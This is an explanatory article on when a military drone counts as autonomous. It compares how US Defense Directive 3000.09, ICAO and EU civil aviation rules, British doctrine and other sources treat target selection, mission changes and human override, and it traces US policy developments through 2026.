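# When a military drone counts as autonomous: target selection, mission changes and human override

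## Automated and autonomous aircraft: the two questions

An unmanned aircraft system consists of an aircraft with no one aboard, its control station, its data links and its ground crew. Armed forces use these systems to observe and to carry weapons, and some of the aircraft are themselves weapons. A loitering munition, for example, is an expendable armed aircraft that circles over an area until it finds or receives a target, then dives on it. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) described drones as remotely piloted, with relatively little automation and a person controlling any use of weapons. It also identified a few weapons that select and engage targets on their own. Governments have discussed such weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms with excessively injurious or indiscriminate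 effects. Much of the difficulty arises because engineers, aviation regulators and arms negotiators use the word "autonomous" in different senses.

### The steps of an attack

An air attack has several steps. The aircraft navigates to an area and searches it. A sensor detects an object, and a person or a program identifies what kind of object it is. To select is then to choose which particular object or person the weapon will attack, to engage is to use force against that target, and to assess is to check the result. Military planners have a similar list, "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess". Lundgren and Wood (2026) use it in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* to show that a weapon may be autonomous at one step and fully under human control at the next.

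The table gives an illustration of each step under three arrangements.

| Step | A person does it | Fixed rules do it | Software chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate | A pilot steers over the data link | An autopilot flies stored waypoints | A planner reroutes around a newly found threat |
| Search | An operator points the camera | The aircraft flies a set pattern over a set area | A planner sends the aircraft where a target seems likeliest |
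| Detect | An operator notices an object on the screen | A receiver flags any signal above a set strength | A trained image model marks likely vehicles |
| Identify | An analyst compares the object with known types | A program matches the signal to a stored list | A trained model assigns the likeliest type |
| Select | A commander names the object to attack | The first object that fits the stored description becomes the target | A program ranks several candidates and takes one |
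| Engage | An operator releases the weapon | The weapon dives as soon as it has a match | A program picks the moment and direction of attack |
| Assess | An analyst studies the footage | The aircraft photographs the site on a set schedule | A program judges the damage and decides whether to strike again |

Real aircraft combine features from different columns, so Scharre and Horowitz consider it meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. A mine and a toaster both use very simple switches and work without a human once switched on, but their tasks differ enormously in risk. The order in which people and machines act also matters. Lundgren and Wood find it much less troubling for a machine to track a target that a person has identified than for a machine to find a target for a person to track.

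Identifying a target and selecting it are easily confused. Software that recognises targets has existed since the 1970s, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a study by Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They reported that its performance at the time dropped rapidly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. Such software may label five vehicles as tanks and leave an operator to decide which of them, if any, to attack. If the weapon automatically attacks the first vehicle labelled a tank, the software has in effect selected the target too.

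### Fixed rules and software that chooses

An automated machine follows a sequence of rules that its designers fixed in advance, so the same input gives a predictable action. An autonomous machine chooses among courses of action without a human making that choice. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) draws a similar distinction between systems that follow rules allowing no deviation and systems that formulate several courses of action and pick one to reach an assigned objective.

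*Autonomy and Automation* (Shively, 2017), a working paper for a panel of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation), uses predictability to distinguish automated systems from autonomous ones. Shively calls any onboard system automated if its software is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same output. The paper reserves the word autonomy for systems with nondeterministic software, which may, over time, produce different outputs from the same inputs.

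Predictability does not cleanly separate automated machines from autonomous ones. A trained neural network will normally give the same label to the same image every time, yet its designers cannot tell from reading the code what label a new image will get. Scharre and Horowitz describe a spectrum that runs from "automatic" devices such as tripwires, through "automated" rule-based machines, to "autonomous" ones whose behaviour nobody can predict directly from the code. They admit that the boundaries are unclear, and they class self-driving cars as automated, which many people would not expect. Lundgren and Wood quote the International Committee of the Red Cross on the lack of any clear technical distinction, and they prefer to treat autonomy as a sliding scale.

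Weapons raise a further difficulty, probably the more important one, because very simple rules can select a target. Suppose a munition carries a stored list of radar signals and one rule, to dive on the first match. Its designers know exactly how it will respond to any given signal, but the soldier who launches it doesn't know which signal it will detect first, because that depends on who switches on a radar in the area during the flight. No person has therefore chosen the particular radar it will strike. The munition is automated by Shively's test but autonomous by most definitions of an autonomous weapon.

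Those definitions don't require a minimum level of intelligence. CNAS (2015), a Washington think tank, made a comparison with Deep Blue, a chess computer that plays on its own without being self-aware. Lundgren and Wood point out that what they call the standard definition, a weapon that can select and engage targets without further human input, covers purely mechanical devices and even landmines. They think this definition is too broad for most purposes but good enough for setting basic norms.

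### In, on and out of the loop

Another set of terms describes the person's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine proceeds on its own, but a person can veto the attack. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part after the machine is activated.

Writers apply these labels inconsistently. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on lethal autonomous weapons, discusses a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within a given area but that a commander can switch off. The gun seems to fit Scharre and Horowitz's definition of "on the loop", which covers a machine that performs a function by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. *Warfare* places it out of the loop because it both selects and engages its targets. The same entry puts a self-aiming rifle on the loop, even though the rifle cannot fire until a person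 has selected the target, which would place it in the loop by the definitions above.

DiNapoli (2026) argues in *The End of the Loop* that the image of a loop suited simpler, linear systems and is no longer useful. The argument has some merit. An operator may have to approve the release of a weapon but have no say in the route or in the order in which a program presents possible targets, and one label for the whole aircraft hides that difference. The terms are still useful when the writer applies them to a single decision and names it.

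Engineers have also graded automation by levels. Sheridan and Verplank drew up the best-known scale in 1978 for remotely controlled undersea vehicles, with ten levels from fully manual to fully automated. In a shipping version that the National Academies reproduce, the computer acts at one level only if the human approves, and at a higher level the human has a limited time to veto the action. Such scales rarely match one another, and Scharre and Horowitz report that the US Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, abandoned levels altogether in 2012.

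### The two questions

The dispute over the sentry gun arises because people confuse two separate questions: whether the machine selects the target or changes the mission, and whether a person can still stop it.

The first question covers mission changes as well as the moment of attack. A mission change is a change of task, area, route or target set that the aircraft makes itself in response to data it receives in flight. Lundgren and Wood imagine missile-armed drones on a reconnaissance flight that find enemy positions, and their human overseers then switch them to a reconnaissance and strike mode. Here people change the mission. If onboard software had made the switch, the aircraft itself would have turned a search into an attack, even if a person still had to approve each shot. Not every mission change is as significant. A detour around a storm does not affect the targets, whereas a new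 search area may include objects that no planner has considered.

The second question concerns human override, a person's power to stop, redirect or take over an action that the machine would otherwise complete. Override is excluded when the design, or the mode the crew chose, provides no way to stop the attack after launch. It is impractical when there is a way to stop the attack but lack of time, a broken link, workload or missing information keeps anyone from using it.

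Shively's working paper contains an early form of this distinction. It classifies systems by whether their software is deterministic and whether the pilot can intervene, cannot because the link has failed, or cannot because the designers decided so. Deterministic software counts as automation in all three situations, so losing the link does not make an automated system autonomous. Nondeterministic software counts as "human/autonomy teaming" when the pilot can intervene and as autonomy when the pilot cannot. Shively expected designers to exclude the pilot from small matters such as metering fuel to the engine, but thought it unlikely that they would do so for complex tasks such as navigation. That judgement was about civil aircraft, and a designer of expendable weapons has less reason to keep a pilot in control to the end.

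Lack of time, like a lost link, can make human override impractical. The clearest cases come from air defence. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that have human-supervised autonomous modes, for attacks that leave too little time for a human to respond. *Warfare* cites the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome as systems that may allow human control, although no person can monitor and react nearly as fast as the machine.

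The two kinds of missing override call for different precautions. When override is excluded, the commander knows this before launch and can allow for it by limiting the area or duration of the flight. Override may also become impractical without warning, for example when an enemy starts to jam the link and the operator can no longer stop the drone.

### Four combinations

| | A person can stop it | No person can stop it |
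|---|---|---|
| The machine neither selects the target nor changes the mission | Drone on a stored route that accepts new commands | Missile that flies to fixed coordinates without recall |
| The machine selects the target or changes the mission | Drone team that plans its own strike under a supervisor | Loitering munition that searches for its own target without recall |

Slide notes on the website of the Federation of American Scientists describe the control modes of an aircraft that belongs in the first cell. In "Auto Flight" it follows a program that the crew loaded before launch, and if all goes to plan the crew never sends it a command. In "Directed Flight" the crew can override the program by ordering the aircraft to hold, land or return to base, or by giving it a new heading, speed or altitude. Such an aircraft is automated even if it flies a whole mission without a command, and the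 crew can override its program only while the link works.

The missile in the next cell is the case most likely to be misclassified. Nobody can call it back after launch, but the lack of an override does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. A person chooses the coordinates before launch, and the missile flies to them even if a bus full of civilians has stopped there in the meantime. Because a person chose where it would strike, the missile did not select its target. Artillery shells are also impossible to recall, and hardly anyone calls them autonomous. The missile would be selecting its own target if it carried a seeker that picked one ship out of several near the coordinates.

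*Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026), published by the British arms manufacturer BAE Systems, describes a scenario that falls in the third cell. A team of drones finds a target, works out the safest route and picks the aircraft best suited to the strike, then waits for a human decision. The scenario is a company's illustration, not evidence of how a fielded system behaves, but it separates the two halves of the first question because the software plans the mission while a person decides on the attack. If the drones were instead set to strike unless the supervisor objected within ten seconds, they would stay in the same cell because the supervisor could still stop them, but the machine would now select and engage by default. Whether ten seconds is enough for a real decision is a question about impractical override, and the design documents alone are not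 enough to answer it.

Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that loitering munitions were the only offensive weapons known to be capable of acquiring and engaging targets autonomously. People decide beforehand how long such a munition may fly, over which area and against what category of target. Within those limits, it finds a particular object and attacks it. If a version accepts no commands after launch, people control the attack only through these limits, and how much control that gives them depends on how narrow the limits are and what else is in the area.

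For weapons, the answer to the first question generally determines the class. The US Defense Department defines autonomous weapons by whether they select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, a definition Horowitz (2025) restates in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Lundgren and Wood find that the characterisation government experts agreed on in Geneva in 2026 largely matches this definition.

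### The civil aviation meaning

Civil aviation authorities define autonomy by the second question, whether the pilot can intervene. ICAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* (2021) reproduces the agency's Circular 328 of 2011, whose glossary defines an autonomous aircraft as one that "does not allow pilot intervention in the management of the flight". It defines an autonomous operation as one in which a remotely piloted aircraft operates without such intervention. According to a note, these terms have no official status within ICAO unless marked otherwise, and neither is marked. Both definitions nevertheless appear in ICAO's later manual on remotely piloted aircraft, from which Shively quotes them. The European Union (2025) similarly defines an autonomous operation in its drone regulation as one in which the aircraft flies "without the remote pilot being able to intervene", and the UK government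 keeps the same words in its civil drone law.

The civil and military definitions both refer to "intervention", but they set different conditions. An autonomous weapon does not need its operator to intervene, though it may allow intervention, whereas an autonomous civil aircraft does not allow any.

ICAO left fully autonomous aircraft out of the rules it was preparing because, according to its circular, the remote pilot is essential to safe and predictable flight among other aircraft and under air traffic control. The pilot is still central to ICAO's work. Its new standards for international flights of remotely piloted aircraft will apply from 26 November 2026, according to ICAO's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*.

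A problem with the civil definition prompted Shively's paper. When the link to a remotely piloted aircraft fails, the aircraft flies without pilot intervention. Read literally, ICAO's manual classed every such flight as an autonomous operation, which put it outside the panel's remit, even though six chapters of the manual discuss lost links.

An accident in Arizona on 25 April 2006 shows how far the meanings can differ. SKYbrary's *Autonomous Operations Basics* (2025), an article in an aviation safety reference, recounts how the pilot of a Predator B on border patrol skipped a checklist while moving control from one console to another and accidentally shut off the fuel, stopping the engine. The pilot expected the aircraft to fly the route stored for a lost link. Instead, on battery power, it shut down its satellite link and its transponder, the device that identifies it to air traffic controllers,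 and crashed within 100 yards of a house.

SKYbrary describes the aircraft after the failure as being in autonomous operation, consistent with ICAO's glossary. The article also quotes definitions from ASTM International, a standards organisation, under which an automated system runs a predefined process that a person may monitor and override, while an autonomous one can determine a new course of action where no plan exists. The Predator was automated under those definitions, because people had planned both the shutdown sequence and the lost-link route beforehand. Likewise, when a military drone loses its link to jamming and follows a stored route home, its flight is an autonomous operation under ICAO's glossary, but losing the link does not change the drone's class under the usual weapon definitions.

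## The US directive: an override does not change the class

The US military classifies its weapons under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, and a later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, replaced it with a longer version on 25 January 2023. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, covers armed aircraft, with or without a crew on board, and guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It does not cover unarmed drones, cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand, such as wire-guided missiles. An unarmed surveillance drone therefore falls outside the directive, even if it plans its own flight.

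### The three definitions

Under the directive's glossary, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it "can select and engage targets" with nothing more from its operator. The definition includes weapons that operators can override, provided the weapons need no further input to select and engage targets.

The Department of Defense calls autonomous weapons that operators can override "operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems". Their design must let operators step in and end an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur", even when the weapon has failed. They are a subclass of autonomous weapons, so an autonomous drone with an added veto button becomes operator-supervised but is still an autonomous weapon.

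A semi-autonomous weapon system should engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". Its software may still find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the weapon to its target. The operator must decide which targets to attack.

The difference is clearest when the operator does nothing. Suppose she switches the weapon on and then walks away from the screen. A semi-autonomous drone that has found five vehicles attacks none of them, because nobody has picked one. An operator-supervised autonomous drone attacks, because her only role was to stop it if she objected.

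The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) defined target selection as the determination that a target "is to be engaged". The 2023 version changes this slightly, to "the identification" of a target "for engagement", which makes selecting a target harder to distinguish from identifying one. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still separates the two steps, since under it software may identify potential targets but not choose among them.

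The directive's definitions don't mention changes of mission. A drone that leaves its route to search a different valley remains semi-autonomous as long as an operator selects whatever it attacks there. The directive restricts this only indirectly, by requiring weapons to complete their engagements within a timeframe and area consistent with the commander's intentions.

### Which weapons need senior review

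The class matters because most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three at both stages. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. Fielding includes the operational use of a prototype, but not tests or exercises.

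Before development, the officials check that the design lets people exercise judgment over the use of force, keeps engagements within limits of time and area, and accounts for the risk to anything that is not a target. They also look at the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they want results from tests under realistic conditions, trained operators, a complete legal review, and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. An approved weapon must go through the process again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.

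The Department of Defense exempts four groups of weapons from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, if they have no mode intended for autonomous use
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only equipment
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by targeting only equipment
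- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack, against equipment

Only weapons with an override can use the two defensive exemptions from senior review. An interceptor that guards an airbase can therefore skip the review only if a human supervises it, but it is an autonomous weapon either way. Weapons that don't need the senior review still go through ordinary procurement and legal checks.

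Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, described how the 2023 version widened these exemptions. He led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, so he knows the text well but is not a neutral judge of it. The earlier version exempted a supervised weapon only if it was in the same place as the people it protected, who could then shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version drops that condition and adds an exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. Scharre noted that the new exemption lacks the wording about sudden or massed attacks. A supervised drone that destroys a radar because the radar threatens another drone could arguably qualify, although the mission looks much like an ordinary strike.

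The directive does not ban any weapon outright. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the update, told Breaking Defense in January 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". An autonomous weapon that targets people does not qualify for the defensive exemptions, but the three officials may approve it. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can also waive the entire senior review. The 2012 version let the deputy secretary waive everything in the review except the legal part. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exception, but a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews of all these weapons.

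Outsiders know little about how the review works. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service, which prepares reports for the US Congress, that no weapon was known to have gone through it. When the organisation asked about this in January 2023, a defense official declined to discuss individual weapons. The absence of known reviews may mean that few weapons needed one, that programmes avoided it by staying in the exempt categories, or that the results are secret.

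### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main requirement applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither version of the directive contains the phrase "in the loop", though readers often take the requirement to mean that a human must approve each attack. Such a rule would make little sense alongside a review process for weapons that select and engage targets by themselves.

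The 2023 version also indicates when people should exercise judgment. Reviewers must check that the design allows for it "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". A commander can therefore exercise judgment before launch, by deciding what type of target the weapon may attack, where, and for how long. For example, she might send a munition to hunt for a certain type of air-defence radar over empty desert for fifteen minutes. She has then made several decisions about the use of force, even though nobody will approve the final dive. If she sends the same munition over a city for six hours, she makes the same kinds of decisions but knows far less about what it will hit.

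The directive does not define "appropriate" or set a minimum. The department can therefore apply one standard to very different weapons, including ship defences that have seconds to react and drones that circle for hours. But an outsider can't tell from the text whether a particular weapon complies. Scharre noted that the department kept the wording unchanged in 2023 and that it had been central to the US position in United Nations talks. Human Rights Watch considered the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems of autonomous weapons.

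The time and area limits are firmer. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within them, it must break off or get more input from an operator. The 2012 version had only the time limit. Scharre takes the added geographic limit to mean that the department cannot field a weapon that roams without bounds. But the directive sets no maximum for either limit, so a large area and a long flight could still be acceptable if they match what the commander intends.

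### Interfaces and testing

An override is useful only if the operator understands what the weapon is doing. The Department of Defense requires controls that trained operators can readily understand and that make clear which actions the operator controls and which the weapon will perform. The controls must also show the system's state and provide clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The directive does not specify how much time an operator needs to veto an attack or how many weapons one person may supervise. Reviewers have to judge from trials whether the arrangement works.

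Testing must be realistic and include an enemy who tries to interfere. Testers also look for unexpected behaviour when the parts of a system work together. If the weapon uses AI, they must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. Scharre noted that one requirement had softened, from tests that "ensure" weapons would work as anticipated in 2012 to tests that provide "sufficient confidence" in 2023. The newer glossary also defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level, since a weapon that never fires would have no failures.

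Monitoring continues after fielding, because a program that recognises vehicles well in one place may do badly in another. Some evidence suggests that the department's practice lags behind its guidelines. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 survey by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The auditors questioned officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said that their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project after deployment. This does not prove a breach of Directive 3000.09, since the tenets come from a separate memo, not all ten projects were weapons and some were at an early stage. But the three answers about monitoring are some cause for concern,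 because the directive also requires it for weapons.

### When communications fail

In 2012 the Department of Defense required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed, they would not select and engage any target that an authorised person had not already selected. Under this rule, a drone that lost its link could finish an attack on the tank its operator had chosen, but it could not select and attack another.

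The 2023 version has no such rule. Scharre, who annotated only the changes he thought most significant, did not comment on its removal. The change may matter less than it appears to, because a drone designed to start choosing targets when it loses its link has an autonomous mode, and a weapon with an autonomous mode cannot use the semi-autonomous exemption. It would need senior review unless it fell within another exemption. But the directive no longer explicitly requires designers to prevent this behaviour.

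The directive now covers degraded communications and jamming through more general requirements. Its definition of failure includes both, and designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures. This definition creates a problem for supervised weapons, whose operators are supposed to be able to end an engagement even "in the event of a weapon system failure". Read literally, this would mean that a drone doesn't count as operator-supervised if its only override depends on a radio link that an enemy could easily jam. A designer might answer that the drone should abort by itself when the link drops, which would satisfy the definition better than an override that needs the link.

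The directive incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". A munition that uses AI and accepts no commands after launch is hard to reconcile with this principle, unless an automatic abort counts. The directive does not settle this, and it does not explicitly ban weapons that nobody can recall after launch.

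### Three invented drones

Three imaginary drones show how the rules fit together. Each carries an explosive warhead, and an army is buying them to attack tanks.

The operator of the first drone sees a tank on her screen and marks it. Software then follows the tank and steers the drone into it, even if the link fails during the last kilometre. The drone is semi-autonomous because she selected the target before the software took over. Neither onboard terminal guidance nor the lack of an override at the end changes this classification.

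The second drone searches an area of ten square kilometres for any tank of a certain model. When it finds one, it shows its operator a picture and attacks after twenty seconds unless she vetoes the attack. Even if she has excellent judgment and a perfect link, the drone is autonomous because it picks the tank and can attack without her. It also belongs to the operator-supervised subclass if she can stop it in time.

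The third drone has the same search program and no link. It is also autonomous, but no operator supervises it. People control it only by choosing the model of tank, the area and the length of the flight.

| Drone | Class | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Homes on the tank she marked | Semi-autonomous | Not needed, unless it also has an autonomous mode |
| Picks a tank and gives her a veto | Operator-supervised autonomous | Needed for this mission, but some defensive missions are exempt |
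| Picks a tank with no link to her | Autonomous | Needed |

If the army wanted the second drone to defend a base against approaching vehicles, the drone might be exempt from the senior review. The third drone would not qualify for that exemption, even on the same mission.

A software update could change the first drone's class. If engineers added the area search as an optional setting, the drone would become a weapon with an autonomous mode and would need review, even if its operators normally left the setting off. Scharre gives the Army's Patriot missile system and the Navy's Aegis combat system as examples of weapons with several modes, and he reads the directive's 2023 wording as clarifying that any weapon with an autonomous mode needs review. The wording is slightly narrower than that, because it refers to modes in which a weapon is "intended to function" autonomously, and supervised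 defensive modes may be exempt.

### The limits of "semi-autonomous"

A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, but the 2012 directive did not define that phrase, so it could be read broadly. If every tank of one model in a valley counts as a specific group, an operator could select the group without having seen any of the tanks, and a weapon that searches the valley for them would be semi-autonomous. On that reading, the second and third drones above would not be classed as autonomous and would not need the senior review.

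The department replied in 2023 by defining the phrase. A specific target group is now a discrete set of potential targets, such as a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft. A type of target, "such as a particular model of tank or aircraft", does not count. Scharre wrote that the phrase had caused considerable confusion, and he considered the new definition the most significant clarification in the directive. The definition answers the objection about searching for a type of target. Under it, an operator selects a group by ordering an attack on the four tanks that a scout has just seen at a bridge, but not by ordering an attack on any tanks near the bridge.

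Homing missiles are harder to classify. The semi-autonomous class includes munitions that lock on to a target after launch, when the operator may be unable to check what the seeker has found. The Department of Defense allows this if the crew's tactics and procedures "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only the selected targets when it switches on. The weapon's class therefore depends partly on how people use it. Suppose the four tanks drive off at 30 kilometres an hour. A missile that arrives after three minutes will find them within 1.5 kilometres of the bridge, but after an hour they could be 30 kilometres away, and the seeker may well find someone else's tanks first. The directive sets no minimum probability or maximum flight time, so it is unclear when careful procedures stop being enough.

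A weapon's class can also depend on how people intend to use it. A July 2026 article in Just Security argued that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, yet the armed forces field them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". The directive's wording makes this possible. It defines an autonomous weapon by capability, as one that "can" select and engage targets without an operator, but the semi-autonomous definition and its exemption depend on what people intend the weapon to do. A munition might have all the software it needs to choose a target while its manual requires the crew always to choose one themselves.

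Procurement officials must record why a weapon does not need senior review, both before development and before fielding. Commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon outside the terms of its exemption. These safeguards are worth having, but both depend on the department policing itself. An outsider who examined the munition could learn what it can do and still not know its class.

### US policy in 2026

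The 2023 revision clarified the rules more than it tightened them. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that experts thought it made the procedure clearer without adding major new limits on autonomous weapons, and Horowitz told the outlet that it was "not a major policy change".

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the order as a sign that the Pentagon would reassess earlier restraints. It also reports that the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic after it refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. That dispute was about the terms on which a company sells software and did not alter Directive 3000.09, which the Congressional Research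 Service (2026) still presented as US policy in March.

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) formally ordered a revision of the directive. It gave the defense secretary (whom it calls the secretary of war) 90 days to issue an update and required a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle. It recommends that the new definition cover the whole chain of software that leads to an attack, whereas the Just Security article argues for tighter definitions within the existing framework.

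The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. No revised directive appears to have been publicly reported by 2 December, so the January 2023 version remains the latest known, although its replacement is overdue. Meanwhile, the department has gone ahead with plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that the command's planners had received new deadlines.

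## Other definitions, from Britain, the Netherlands, China and Human Rights Watch

Under the US directive, a drone that picks its own targets is autonomous even if its operator can stop it. Other definitions give the ability to stop it more weight, or none. A Dutch definition from 2015 covers only attacks that nobody can stop, and China lists having no way to be stopped as one of five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon. Human Rights Watch considers how effective the human supervision is. For years, Britain counted a machine as autonomous only if it could understand what its commander wanted.

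### Britain: understanding the commander's intent

The British definitions come from the Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Joint Doctrine Note 3/10, 2010), a short note on terminology. Companies and academics were using "automatic" and "autonomous" interchangeably, sometimes for the same aircraft, and the ministry wanted simple definitions that kept the two apart. It defined an automated system in the usual way, as one that follows preset rules and produces predictable output. It defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction", which combines that understanding with what it perceives around it to choose among several courses of action without depending on human oversight.

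The ministry expected autonomous systems to be, in effect, self-aware, with an understanding of the situation equal to a human's, and it concluded that no aircraft in service or in development qualified. It expected manufacturers to describe increasingly complex aircraft as autonomous, but told readers to call them automated as long as they followed prewritten rules and lacked human levels of understanding. Even an aircraft that flew its whole mission, from take-off to landing, without human intervention was only "fully automated". By this test, a munition that dives on the first radar signal to match its stored list is clearly automated.

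The ministry separated the terms for a legal reason. It already had procedures for clearing automated systems for military use, but it expected difficulty clearing autonomous ones because nobody could reliably predict what they would do.

A second note, *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Joint Doctrine Note 2/11), replaced the first in 2011 and kept its definitions. It gave the example of an aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who authorises any attack. It then said that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be only a small technical step, and would be lawful if the control system could apply the laws of war. The Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Joint Doctrine Publication 0-30.2), which replaced that note in 2017, repeated the example but left out the passage about letting the aircraft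 fire based on its own sensors.

The 2017 publication kept the test of higher-level intent almost word for word. It also kept a remark that human oversight and control "may still be present" in an autonomous system. An aircraft was therefore autonomous if it understood its commander's intent and automated if it merely followed rules, whether or not a person could supervise or stop it.

Using these terms, the ministry stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. It added that such systems did not yet exist and were unlikely to for many years, "if at all". It also promised that British weapons would always be under human control. For weapons with automatic modes, it counted setting the mode's parameters as human control. Its example was Phalanx, a ship-defence gun in service since the 1980s. The ministry argued that the gun's speed could make compliance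 with the law easier to show, provided there was clearly no time for a human to respond to incoming fire.

The ministry was stricter about data links than its definitions required. It reasoned that on a long mission in a complex setting, whoever holds legal responsibility must supervise to some degree throughout. Any armed system in service would therefore need a two-way link to its controllers, although the link might not have to be continuous.

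The ministry's 2017 definition of "unmanned aircraft" narrowed the policy further by excluding any system designed mainly to deliver a warhead and not meant to be recovered. Loitering munitions generally fit that description. So even if the army had bought a munition that chose its own targets, the ministry's statement that Britain had no "armed autonomous aircraft systems" would have remained true.

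### Parliament's criticism and the present wording

In April 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence called the British definition "clearly out of step" with the rest of the world's. According to *Lords AI committee*, by the British campaign group Article 36, the committee complained that the definition limited Britain's part in the international debate and made it harder for governments to agree on a common one. The committee wanted the definition changed within eight months, with a panel of military and AI experts settling the new wording. Army Technology, a trade publication, quoted the committee's warning that Britain might end up "stumbling through a semantic haze into dangerous territory".

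The ministry did not make the change. In its written answer (Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Defence*), it noted that the CCW's expert group had yet to agree on a definition. But the committee had asked only for wording "the same, or similar" to what others used, and most governments were already discussing much simpler machines than the one the ministry had in mind.

Britain dropped the test of higher-level intent in 2022, when the third edition of the Ministry of Defence's *UK Air Power* replaced the 2017 publication. It now uses NATO's definitions. An automated system responds to inputs by following "a predetermined set of rules to provide a predictable outcome". An autonomous system "decides and acts to accomplish desired goals, within defined parameters", using acquired knowledge and a developing awareness of its situation. Its actions may be unpredictable.

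A machine no longer has to understand anyone's intentions to count as autonomous, which brings the category much closer to existing technology. But Lundgren and Wood also note that the new wording is still narrower than the US one. It depends on how the machine reaches a decision, so a simple munition that selects a target by fixed rules can still count as automated. Expendable aircraft now count as uncrewed aircraft, but cruise missiles still don't, and it is unclear whether a long-range loitering munition would.

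The ministry also uses the phrase "fully autonomous" for weapons "with no human involvement at all", and it maintains that none exist. No weapon could ever meet that description literally, since someone must at least build it and send it out. The next sentence of the doctrine warns that a "fully automated" system is unpredictable, although the doctrine defines automated systems as predictable a page earlier. "Automated" is presumably a slip for "autonomous". Britain still says it has no armed autonomous aircraft, in the same words as before.

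In December 2023 a second Lords committee, on AI in weapon systems, proposed a definition of "fully" autonomous weapons close to the US one, but limited to lethal force. "Partially" autonomous weapons would have varying degrees of autonomy in functions such as identification and engagement. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, had urged the committee to keep "higher level intent" out of any new definition, because the phrase set a technical standard that might be unattainable and differed from the usage of many other states.

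The Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) rejected the committee's proposal and declined to adopt any official definition of an autonomous weapon "at this time". The government said that campaigners and other states tended to treat an official definition as the starting point for a ban, which it considered a threat to British defence at a time of Russian aggression in Ukraine. It also objected that the committee's wording was based only on what a weapon could do at one stage of its life, regardless of the controls people applied at other stages. A ban might then cover a weapon that its operators never allowed to act autonomously, because of its "underlying system potential".

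Instead of a definition, the government offered "context-appropriate human involvement" throughout a weapon's life, from design and testing to the review after an attack. A fast air-defence system or an engagement at sea might warrant more autonomy than an attack in a crowded city. This approach is sensible, but the government also said it opposed autonomous weapons that operated without meaningful human control, and without a definition it is hard to know which weapons it meant.

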